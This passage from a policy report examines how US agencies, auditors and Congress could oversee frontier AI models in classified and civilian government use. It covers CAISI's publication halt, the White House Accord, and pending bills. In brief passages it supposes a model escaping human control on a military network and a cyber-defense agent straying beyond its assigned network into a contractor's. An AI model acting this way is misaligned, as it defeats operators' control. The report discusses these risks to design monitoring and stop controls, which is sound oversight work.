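| Usage policy | Weakened: fewer limits, in contract only (court record) | Weakened: all lawful purposes, with some limits (contract text) | Weakened: any lawful use, with softly worded limits (press) | Weakened: all lawful uses; other limits unknown (press) |
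| The lab's own monitoring | Removed (court record) | Kept in some form (company); oversight terms redacted | Unknown | Unknown |
| Testing before release | Kept (company) | Unknown for military versions | Unknown for military versions | Unknown for military versions |
| Public reporting | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened |

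## Who can see test results and check classified use

OpenAI says it controls the safeguards on its models in the Pentagon's classified cloud. That may well be true, but nobody outside the company and the government can confirm it, so OpenAI cannot show the public that it has kept this commitment.

If a lab promises to publish a safety report with each new model, anyone can check by looking for the report. It is much harder to check a promise that nobody will use a model to track Americans, because a single session could break it. A checker who reads 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and finds no violations can be about 95% confident that fewer than one session in 1,000 breaks the rule. If the network handles a million sessions a year, there could still be nearly 1,000 violations. Searching for suspicious sessions, such as those containing American phone numbers, would probably work better than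 random sampling, but only if the checker knows what to look for.

### What a checker needs

Someone who wants to check how officials use a model on a classified network needs five things:

1. A security clearance, and the agency's agreement that the checker needs to see this particular program.
2. Access to logs of what users asked and what the model answered, which somebody must have kept.
3. Enough technical skill to tell a prohibited use from an ordinary one that looks odd.
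4. Independence from the people under review.
5. The power to act on a finding, or a direct route to someone who has it.

None of the main candidates clearly has all five.

| Checker | Clearance | Logs | Technical skill | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's cleared staff | Yes | Only if the government allows it | High | Low | Depends on the contract |
| Agency's own testers | Yes | Usually obtainable | Varies | Low | Can advise commanders |
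| Inspectors general | Yes | Broad, but the Secretary can block some Pentagon inquiries | Limited | Moderate | Recommend changes; refer crimes to prosecutors |
| GAO | Yes | Broad, but weaker for intelligence work | Moderate | High | Recommend changes; report to Congress |
| Congressional committees | Yes | By request or subpoena | Low | High, but partisan | Funding, laws and subpoenas |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Yes | Broad, for counterterrorism only | Limited | Weakened | Recommend changes, if it has a quorum |
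| CAISI's testers | Some | No general right to them | High | In doubt | None |

A lab's own staff know its model best. OpenAI has engineers inside the military, but the government redacted the contract section that might show whether they can read logs. OpenAI also earns money from the military, whose use they would be checking. An agency's testers can get onto the network more easily, but they usually work for the leaders who want to use the tool, and the Pentagon's Responsible AI office is badly short of staff.

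Inspectors general are more independent and have broad legal access to records. But the Secretary of Defense can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing an inquiry that involves operational plans or intelligence, if that is necessary for national security. The Secretary must then explain the decision to Congress. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's, which may make their successors more cautious.

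GAO works for Congress, so the president can't easily pressure it. It has auditors with security clearances, but it can't sue to get records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. Its October report on the Pentagon's AI covered plans, staffing and guidance, which is a very different kind of audit from reading users' prompts.

Congressional committees have the most power because they can withhold money or change the law. Members can see classified information without a clearance, though their staff need one. But few committees have anyone who could analyze a million model sessions. A senator acting alone, as Elizabeth Warren did when she wrote letters about the Pentagon's AI contracts, can't compel an answer.

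The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, should be a good candidate for checking surveillance. But Trump removed three of its members in January 2025, leaving it with one, and it needs three for a quorum. Without a quorum, the board can't open new investigations. Even with every seat filled, it would have no authority over most military uses of AI, such as choosing targets in a conventional war.

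CAISI has the right skills and can do some of its testing in classified environments. Its tests can show that a model would help with mass surveillance if asked, but not whether anyone has asked it to.

The center is also small and politically exposed. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that some attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Burns's replacement resigned within months.

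### The halt to CAISI's publications

In early June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while they carried out the June 2 executive order. The Wall Street Journal first reported the instruction, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized that report. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials behind the instruction. CAISI was expected to continue testing models and working with other agencies.

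The reported motive was officials' growing worry that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The White House did not publicly confirm this. Its spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda, but that statement doesn't explain why one of them had to stop publishing.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on June 26. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role in testing and agreed that foreign adversaries might exploit American models. But he argued that published findings help outside researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible."

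Publication resumed within weeks, at least for Chinese models. On July 17 CAISI released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and that its safeguards let it help develop cyberattacks. Six days later CAISI and Britain published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and CAISI later assessed GLM-5.3.

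ABC News' statement in November that the center had stopped publishing its research was therefore too broad. The center has also issued guidance since June, including a document on handling incidents during training and testing. But as of December 6, all the model evaluations NIST had listed since June were of Chinese models.

The halt may have changed less than it first appeared, because CAISI's published evaluations before June were also mostly of Chinese models. The last one devoted to an American model appears to be a joint test with Britain from 2024. The newer reports may also leave out some findings. In August Representative Ro Khanna complained to the Commerce Department that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on content manipulation from its evaluations of Chinese models. He considered this a critical gap because such results could help identify disinformation (Khanna,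 2026).

### What the June order requires officials to report

Executive Order 14409 of June 2 doesn't require anyone to report test results to Congress or the public. The order directs officials to share assessments of models' hacking abilities with developers and researchers "as appropriate." Breaking Defense pointed out that a developer might therefore never learn its own model's result. Budd read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share, but the sentence he relied on more naturally refers to the director's decision to label a model.

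Tech Policy Press criticized the order for requiring no unclassified summary for Congress, giving GAO no role, and leaving no way to get the benchmark or its results through freedom-of-information requests. The first criticism is correct. The other two are only partly right, because an executive order can't cancel GAO's legal powers or the Freedom of Information Act. But the act exempts properly classified records, so a request for the benchmark would almost certainly fail.

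The White House kept the voluntary testing framework secret, and officials wouldn't say who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), and said the country could not regulate its most important technology with "secret, voluntary rules." In September, a coalition argued in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress, which was writing AI legislation, needed to know what the administration was already doing.

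### The White House Accord and its auditors

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of protection:

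1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including its potential for cyber, biological and chemical harm, and keep it from hacking systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls.
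4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone involved.

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The companies agreed to its first deadlines in December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work.

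These layers could be useful even if no law requires them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that an internal audit team can give a board and regulators more confidence in a company's safety controls, if the team is independent and reports directly to the board. The outside auditor's independence is harder to secure, because the company chooses the auditor, and one who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims already rest on tests by the companies or by assessors they select.

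These auditors probably could not examine a classified deployment. None of the four layers, as Mascellino described them, exempts classified deployments, but a lab can't invite an auditor onto a network that the government controls. The auditing firm and its staff would need clearances, and the agency would have to agree that they needed access. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months. At that pace, a firm that starts on December 31 would finish in mid-2028. Some large consulting firms already have clearances and could start sooner, though they would still need the agency's permission.

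The lab also can't give the auditor data it doesn't have. Anthropic couldn't see Claude Gov's prompts or risk scores, so its auditor couldn't have seen them either. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle might hold the logs an auditor would want, but they did not sign the Accord.

The task force's chair, Jay Clayton, is the Director of National Intelligence, and one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, is the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic. They are well placed to arrange access for auditors, but their own agencies use the models. In October the task force told labs to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The system would be more complete if agencies also had to tell labs about misuse.

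### A suspected violation on an isolated network

Suppose a lab supplies a model to a military command through a cloud company. The contract forbids using the model to deliberately track Americans, and the command's network has no connection to the lab. A lab engineer with a security clearance is helping the command with a software problem and overhears an analyst mention a list of American protest organizers. The list may have an innocent explanation, such as that someone has threatened the organizers.

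The engineer can't simply call the lab's chief executive, because sharing classified details with someone who lacks the clearance or the need to know can be a crime. The engineer can tell a cleared manager at the company, who can ask the command's contracting officer whether the use was permitted. The contracting officer or the commander could have someone pull the logs, which might settle the matter in a day. But if the commander approved the list, the commander would be answering the question while having the most to lose from an honest answer.

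The cloud company may be able to read the logs as well, but it works for the Pentagon and never promised the lab that it would look for violations. If the command refuses to explain, the lab has few good options:

- It can decline to provide a newer version, but the old one will keep running.
- It can't remotely switch off the installed copy.
- It can sue for breach of contract, but the government may invoke the state secrets privilege. In a 2011 dispute over a canceled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that if secrecy prevents a court from deciding such a case, neither side gets relief.

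Even asking the question carries some risk, since Michael held a similar question against Anthropic when he justified the supply chain label. Another lab might reasonably say nothing, especially if its only basis for asking is one overheard remark.

The engineer could go to the Pentagon's inspector general instead. Federal law protects contractors' employees from retaliation for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing, with different rules for intelligence work. The inspector general could get the logs, interview the analyst and refer a crime to prosecutors. But if the tracking broke the contract but not the law, the inspector general might treat it as a commercial dispute. A complaint to the armed services or intelligence committees could have more effect, because they can question the Secretary and threaten the program's funding. The committees would probably still rely on the inspector general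 to examine the logs.

The other reviewers would probably get involved later, if at all. GAO could audit the command's controls if Congress asked. CAISI could test whether the model complies with requests to track people. The lab's outside auditor could check whether the company followed up on the engineer's report. The Americans on the list would probably find out only through a leak or a public congressional hearing.

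The inspector general's office is the most promising way to check classified use, because it can both see the logs and question the people involved. It would work better if the contract required the command to keep the logs for several years and gave the lab a named contact there with a security clearance.

### How much secrecy is justified

Security is a strong reason to keep some of this information secret. Prompts on a military network can reveal targets, informants and plans. An enemy who learned from a detailed report that a model fails to recognize a certain kind of decoy would know which decoys to build. A public ranking of models' hacking skills could help criminals decide which model to steal.

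These reasons are weaker for basic facts about a test, such as which version of the model the testers used, when they ran the test, and whether the model's safeguards were on. Another agency needs those facts to decide whether it can rely on the result. If a veterans' hospital can't get them, it may repeat the test, trust the vendor or skip the question. Secrecy also makes errors harder to correct, since a developer that can't see its score can't point out that the testers set up its model badly.

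Officials can often release part of a result. For example, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. The most capable American models, which the report doesn't name, averaged 28.5 steps. The report also says that testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, which stay on in the public versions. A company can use these results to decide how urgently to improve its defenses, but an agency choosing between two American models would need to know which one is more dangerous.

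Tech Policy Press suggested another compromise, in which the government would keep its hacking tests classified but publish a simple screening rule, based on computing power or capabilities, so that developers know whether officials are reviewing their model. It also described a bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees when it receives a report of a serious incident, so Congress would hear about some failures that the public couldn't.

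The intelligence agencies already publish yearly statistics on some of their surveillance, such as the number of foreign targets, without naming anyone. They could do the same for AI by reporting how many classified deployments an inspector general checked, how many sessions the inspectors read and how many violations they found. Congress should decide in advance which numbers the agencies must publish, because officials could otherwise release only the flattering ones without the public knowing.

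## Whether one government should have one standard

Some of these problems would shrink if every agency followed the same rules, but a government can share rules in several ways. There are four main arrangements:

1. A uniform rulebook. Every agency follows identical requirements and may not add to them or drop any.
2. A common floor. Every agency meets the same minimum and may add stricter rules of its own.
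3. Separate rules with mandatory reciprocity. Each agency writes its own rules, but when another agency has already run a test that those rules require, it must accept the result.
4. Full discretion. Each agency writes its own rules and decides whose results to trust.

A floor limits how lenient an agency can be, while reciprocity limits how much testing it can repeat, so a government could have both.

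The United States mostly has the fourth arrangement, with elements of the others. M-25-21 sets a floor for high-impact AI at civilian agencies, and FedRAMP provides some reciprocity for cloud security. NSPM-12 already sets a cybersecurity floor for classified systems. A floor for AI would extend that approach to how models behave.

### The case for a common floor

The argument for a minimum standard shared by all agencies has four premises: the same model carries some of the same risks in every agency, one agency can test for those risks on behalf of the others, sharing the results costs less than repeating the tests, and no agency's mission needs an exception.

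The first premise is mostly right. A model's abilities are in its weights, so if it can write attack code at a veterans' hospital, it can do so at an Army base. Opponents can reply that agencies rarely run exactly the same system. The military's version may refuse less, and an agent on an isolated network can't attack a bank. But isolation only changes what the model could damage, which on a secret network might include war plans. The premise is much weaker for refusals, which an agency can change with a filter or further training.

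Testing a model once for the whole government is harder to defend. NIST has warned that common ways of reporting benchmark results can misstate their uncertainty, so a single official test could give every agency the same false confidence. This is a good reason not to have a government-wide pass mark, but a weaker reason to leave testing to each agency, because careful testing needs scarce experts and most agencies have few. A central tester could share its results along with their uncertainties, and it would have to test each version of the model.

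Sharing an evaluation usually costs less than repeating it. Suppose a thorough biosecurity evaluation costs $500,000 and 12 agencies use the same model. They would spend $6 million if each ran its own evaluation, but $940,000 if one agency ran it and the other 11 each spent $40,000 studying the results.

Secrecy could cancel the savings from sharing test results, since a hospital might have to get security clearances for staff and buy secure storage to read a classified result. An unclassified summary would be enough for most buyers. Some tests are also so cheap that sharing the result makes little sense. If an automated test takes an afternoon and $2,000 of computing, the hospital should get the test itself and run it on its own copy of the model.

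The last premise is false as stated. A unit responding to an intrusion may need a new model before its testing is finished. Defenders of a minimum standard would do better to claim that no mission needs a permanent exemption. Officials could then waive a test in an emergency, in writing and for a fixed time. M-25-21 already allows waivers, and NSPM-11 allows one-year exceptions to its vendor rules. Someone outside the agency would have to monitor compliance, because around the April 2026 deadline several civilian agencies relabeled their tools, while only one waiver became public.

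The NSA needs models that are good at hacking, but this is a reason to exempt it from the minimum standard only if the standard bans that ability. A standard that only required agencies to know how well a model can hack would help the NSA choose a model.

### The case for mission-specific rules

Supporters of separate rules argue that it would be absurd to set the same acceptable error rate for a benefits chatbot and a targeting aid, because the contexts differ. If the chatbot gets one answer in 50 wrong, a caseworker can correct the mistake, but if the targeting aid gets one building in 50 wrong, people who should have been safe may die.

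However, these differences don't match the boundaries between agencies. A veterans' hospital and a military clinic do nearly the same work under different rules, while the Pentagon runs both payroll systems and missiles. Supporters of separate rules can reply that rules should follow the mission, as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does, so that clinical rules would apply to every clinic, whichever department ran it. This is sensible, but it gives up the usual reason for letting each department write its own rules.

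Testing also depends on local expertise. An intelligence agency's linguists know which mistranslations matter, and no central tester could replace them. But agencies, including the Pentagon, are often short of people who know how to test a model. A central team can design the test and have the linguists grade the answers. CAISI's interagency taskforce already combines expertise in roughly this way.

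Supporters also worry that a single tester's mistake would spread to every agency. If ten agencies rely on one test that has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, there is a 30% chance that all ten will use the flawed model. If each agency instead runs its own independent test and keeps the result to itself, there is about a 97% chance that at least one will miss the flaw. The average number of exposed agencies is three in both cases, and separate testing reduces it only if an agency that finds the flaw warns the others.

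Still, a flaw shared by every agency could be much worse than flaws in three of them, especially if a foreign military found it first. This is a good reason to give the most dangerous systems a second test that works differently from the first, since similar tests tend to miss the same flaws.

The final worry, that a weak common standard could displace strong local ones, has a recent parallel between Congress and the states. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would have barred states from putting new obligations on AI developers in areas such as incident reporting and independent audits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) listed California's SB 53 among the laws the bill targeted. In September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged senators to set a strong federal floor without eliminating strong state laws "in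 exchange for weaker federal standards." The bill's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws.

A minimum standard lets agencies be stricter, but in practice it can become the maximum, because a budget office may not want to pay for more. The law can encourage this too. For example, it requires agencies to presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate. That presumption suits encryption, which works much the same way everywhere, but it would be a mistake for model behavior, where an agency shouldn't have to justify testing a model on its own work.

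### A benefits chatbot

How well the arrangements work depends on what the model is used for. Suppose a civilian agency uses a chatbot to answer claimants' questions and flag doubtful claims for review. The chatbot's worst likely failure is telling eligible people not to apply, and many of them would never learn that the answer was wrong.

A uniform rulebook would work fairly well here if it were written for civilian services, because claimants need a way to appeal and a person to talk to. A floor would work at least as well and would let the agency add tests in the languages its claimants speak. Reciprocity would help less, because another agency's chatbot may have passed its tests on different eligibility rules, and its accuracy score would then be weak evidence of this chatbot's accuracy.

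CAISI's findings would have some value even for an agency running a routine public chatbot. Anyone can use the chatbot, including people seeking instructions for making a weapon, so the agency needs to know what the model can do and whether its safeguards work.

Giving agencies full discretion is the weakest choice. The people the chatbot harms are poorly placed to complain, and the uneven response to the April deadline shows how far agencies can fall short even when a minimum standard exists.

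### A cyber-defense agent

A government might buy an agent that finds and repairs security flaws in its networks. To be useful, the agent has to be good at hacking. A uniform rule that capped hacking ability would keep the best tools from defenders, and one loose enough for this agent would be too loose for an office assistant.

The greater risk is that the agent will go beyond its instructions, for instance by following a connection into a contractor's network. Every agency that uses the agent faces this risk, so a common minimum standard makes sense. It could require a test of whether the agent stays inside its assigned network, a log of its actions, and a reliable way for the operator to stop it.

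Mandatory reciprocity would be most useful for this model. CISA and the NSA could build a realistic practice network together, test the agent in it and both use the results. They would still need separate rules on use, because the NSA may have authority to break into a foreign network and CISA doesn't. Under the present arrangement, the NSA had Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026 but CISA didn't.

Each agency would also need to check the agent on its own equipment, because a repair that is harmless on an office server might shut down a hospital's monitors.

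### A targeting aid

The third model studies images and intercepted messages and ranks buildings as possible military targets. An officer decides which to attack.

The civilian rules don't suit this job well, because the people in a building can't appeal before a strike. But full discretion leaves the most dangerous of the three models with the fewest guaranteed checks. The directive on autonomous weapons probably doesn't cover the aid, because a person selects the targets.

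A minimum standard would help by requiring the command to test the aid on realistic cases before relying on it, record which version produced each ranking, and let someone outside the command examine the records. The standard could not settle how certain the officer must be or how much time the officer needs to check each building, which are questions for military rules that apply the law of armed conflict.

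Reciprocity would be risky if officials interpreted it too broadly. An intelligence agency might find that a model recognizes tanks correctly 98% of the time in clear weather. A military command should be able to use that result, but it should still test the model in smoke and against enemy decoys.

### Which requirements could be common

In all three cases, the agencies could share the duty to do something while deciding many of the details for themselves.

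| Common duty | What should depend on the mission |
|---|---|
| Know which version of the model is in use and what dangerous abilities it has | Which abilities are acceptable |
| Test the model on the actual job before relying on it | The test cases and the acceptable error rate |
| Test again after a significant change | How much of the test to repeat |
| Keep records that someone outside the office can examine | Who that person is and what clearance they need |
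| Warn other agencies about serious failures | How much detail to remove first |
| Put any waiver in writing, with an end date | Who can grant one in an emergency |

Appeals, public feedback and public inventories should stay compulsory for civilian services, where they protect people who have no other way to challenge a decision, but they don't belong in a minimum standard for the whole government. Permitted uses can't be entirely the same across agencies either, because Congress has given agencies different powers.

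The best arrangement is therefore probably a short list of minimum requirements for every agency, with separate rules for each kind of mission. Agencies would also accept one another's measurements of what a model can do. A uniform rulebook would either hinder the military or be too vague to protect claimants. Accepting other agencies' measurements without shared minimum requirements would encourage vendors to start with the most lenient agency.

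### Three proposals in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI, none of them law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them and finds that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
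|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests or assesses | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, with power to block release |
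| Government and classified use | Partly covered (July text) | Unclear | Unclear |
| Must other agencies accept the results? | No such duty (July text) | Unclear | Unclear |

All three proposals are mainly about developers, so they could give agencies a common source of information about a model but not common rules for using it. For example, a benefits office would still have to check for itself whether its chatbot gave correct advice.

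The version of the FRONTIER Act that Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced in July has the most detailed public text on government use. It had six sponsors, three from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally on the new version, so the text on government use may have changed.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Like California's law, it excludes lawful activity by the federal government, such as an airstrike. A developer would probably still have to plan for its model escaping human control on a military network, because the escape would not be the government's activity.

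A developer normally has to publish a report on a new or substantially modified frontier model by the time it deploys the model. If it must keep a deployment confidential for national security, it can delay publication but has to send the report to a new under secretary of commerce. A civilian official would therefore learn that a special military version existed and how the developer had assessed its catastrophic risks, but the report would not cover how officers used the model.

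The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organization, which would report at least every six months on whether the company was controlling catastrophic risks well enough. The company would choose the organization, as under the White House Accord, but Commerce could revoke the organization's license or order a new assessment to check its findings. Other agencies could read the public versions of these reports, but the July text does not require them to do so or to accept the conclusions. Incident reports could be difficult to share, because the under secretary must limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

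The MONITOR Act would require a license for advanced models. Hashim and colleagues thought this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), which the senator wrote in September, had praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies. Other agencies would find a license easy to understand, but they could also easily read too much into it. A busy official might wrongly treat approval to release a model as evidence that the model can rank targets.

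The bill's license requirement may not cover classified use, depending on how the bill defines "release." If the word means only public release, a lab could supply a model solely to a classified network without a license.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most for common testing. Government evaluators would test models before companies deployed them internally or externally, so other agencies would not have to rely on a tester hired by the developer. Supplying a model to the Pentagon seems to count as external deployment, unless the final text exempts it. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities and require the company to keep a specified level of human oversight.

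The sponsors released an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Their proposal is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, though the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most measures would start in September 2028, eight months after the Pentagon's deadline for assessing its major AI systems.

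### Emergency powers

The July FRONTIER Act would set a single procedure across the government for restricting a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Only the commerce secretary could impose the restriction, and even the president would have to use that procedure.

The bill might have improved the handling of Anthropic's Fable 5, which Commerce restricted in June 2026 with a private letter. The secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. The first order would lapse within 45 days, and Congress would get a copy within three days. But these limits apply only when the stated reason is an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce might still use export controls if it cited worries about foreign spies. The bill also wouldn't have stopped the Pentagon from excluding Anthropic, because its reason was that the company might deny it a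 function.

The bill does little to prevent the other problem from June, when parts of the NSA lost access to a model they were using. The secretary must consult the new under secretary but not the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. The order goes to the commerce and judiciary committees, which aren't the NSA's main overseers. The bill allows an order to cover only some people or purposes, so the secretary could exempt government users, but only if the secretary thinks to do so in time.

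Other legislators want to give emergency power to a different department. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal by Rep. Ted Lieu that would let Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. If Congress passed both bills as written, lawyers would have to work out which department was in charge. A provision in the July FRONTIER text is meant to prevent this by setting aside any other law that doesn't expressly refer to the bill's emergency section.

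### The defense and intelligence bills

Congress may find it easier to change the rules for military and intelligence AI through the yearly authorization bills, which it nearly always passes in some form. The fiscal 2026 defense act already gave both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies testing duties, but it didn't require the Pentagon's other components to accept the intelligence agencies' test results.

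Senator Mark Kelly's provision in the Senate defense bill for fiscal 2027 would keep humans in authority over lethal force. It would affect vendors indirectly, because a contract that allows "any lawful use" does not cover a use that Congress has made illegal. The limit would therefore apply to every supplier's model, including models from companies that never asked for such a limit.

Schiff's separate bill, the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, would set guardrails for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and for surveillance systems that use AI, according to UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI*. The bill could matter for the targeting aid if its definition of semi-autonomous systems covers software that only recommends targets.

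The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) dates from May 20, about two weeks before the White House issued NSPM-11, so it could not reflect the memorandum's new testing methods. Lawmakers could still use the final defense and intelligence bills to make the Pentagon and the spy agencies accept each other's results when they have tested the same version of a model for the same thing.
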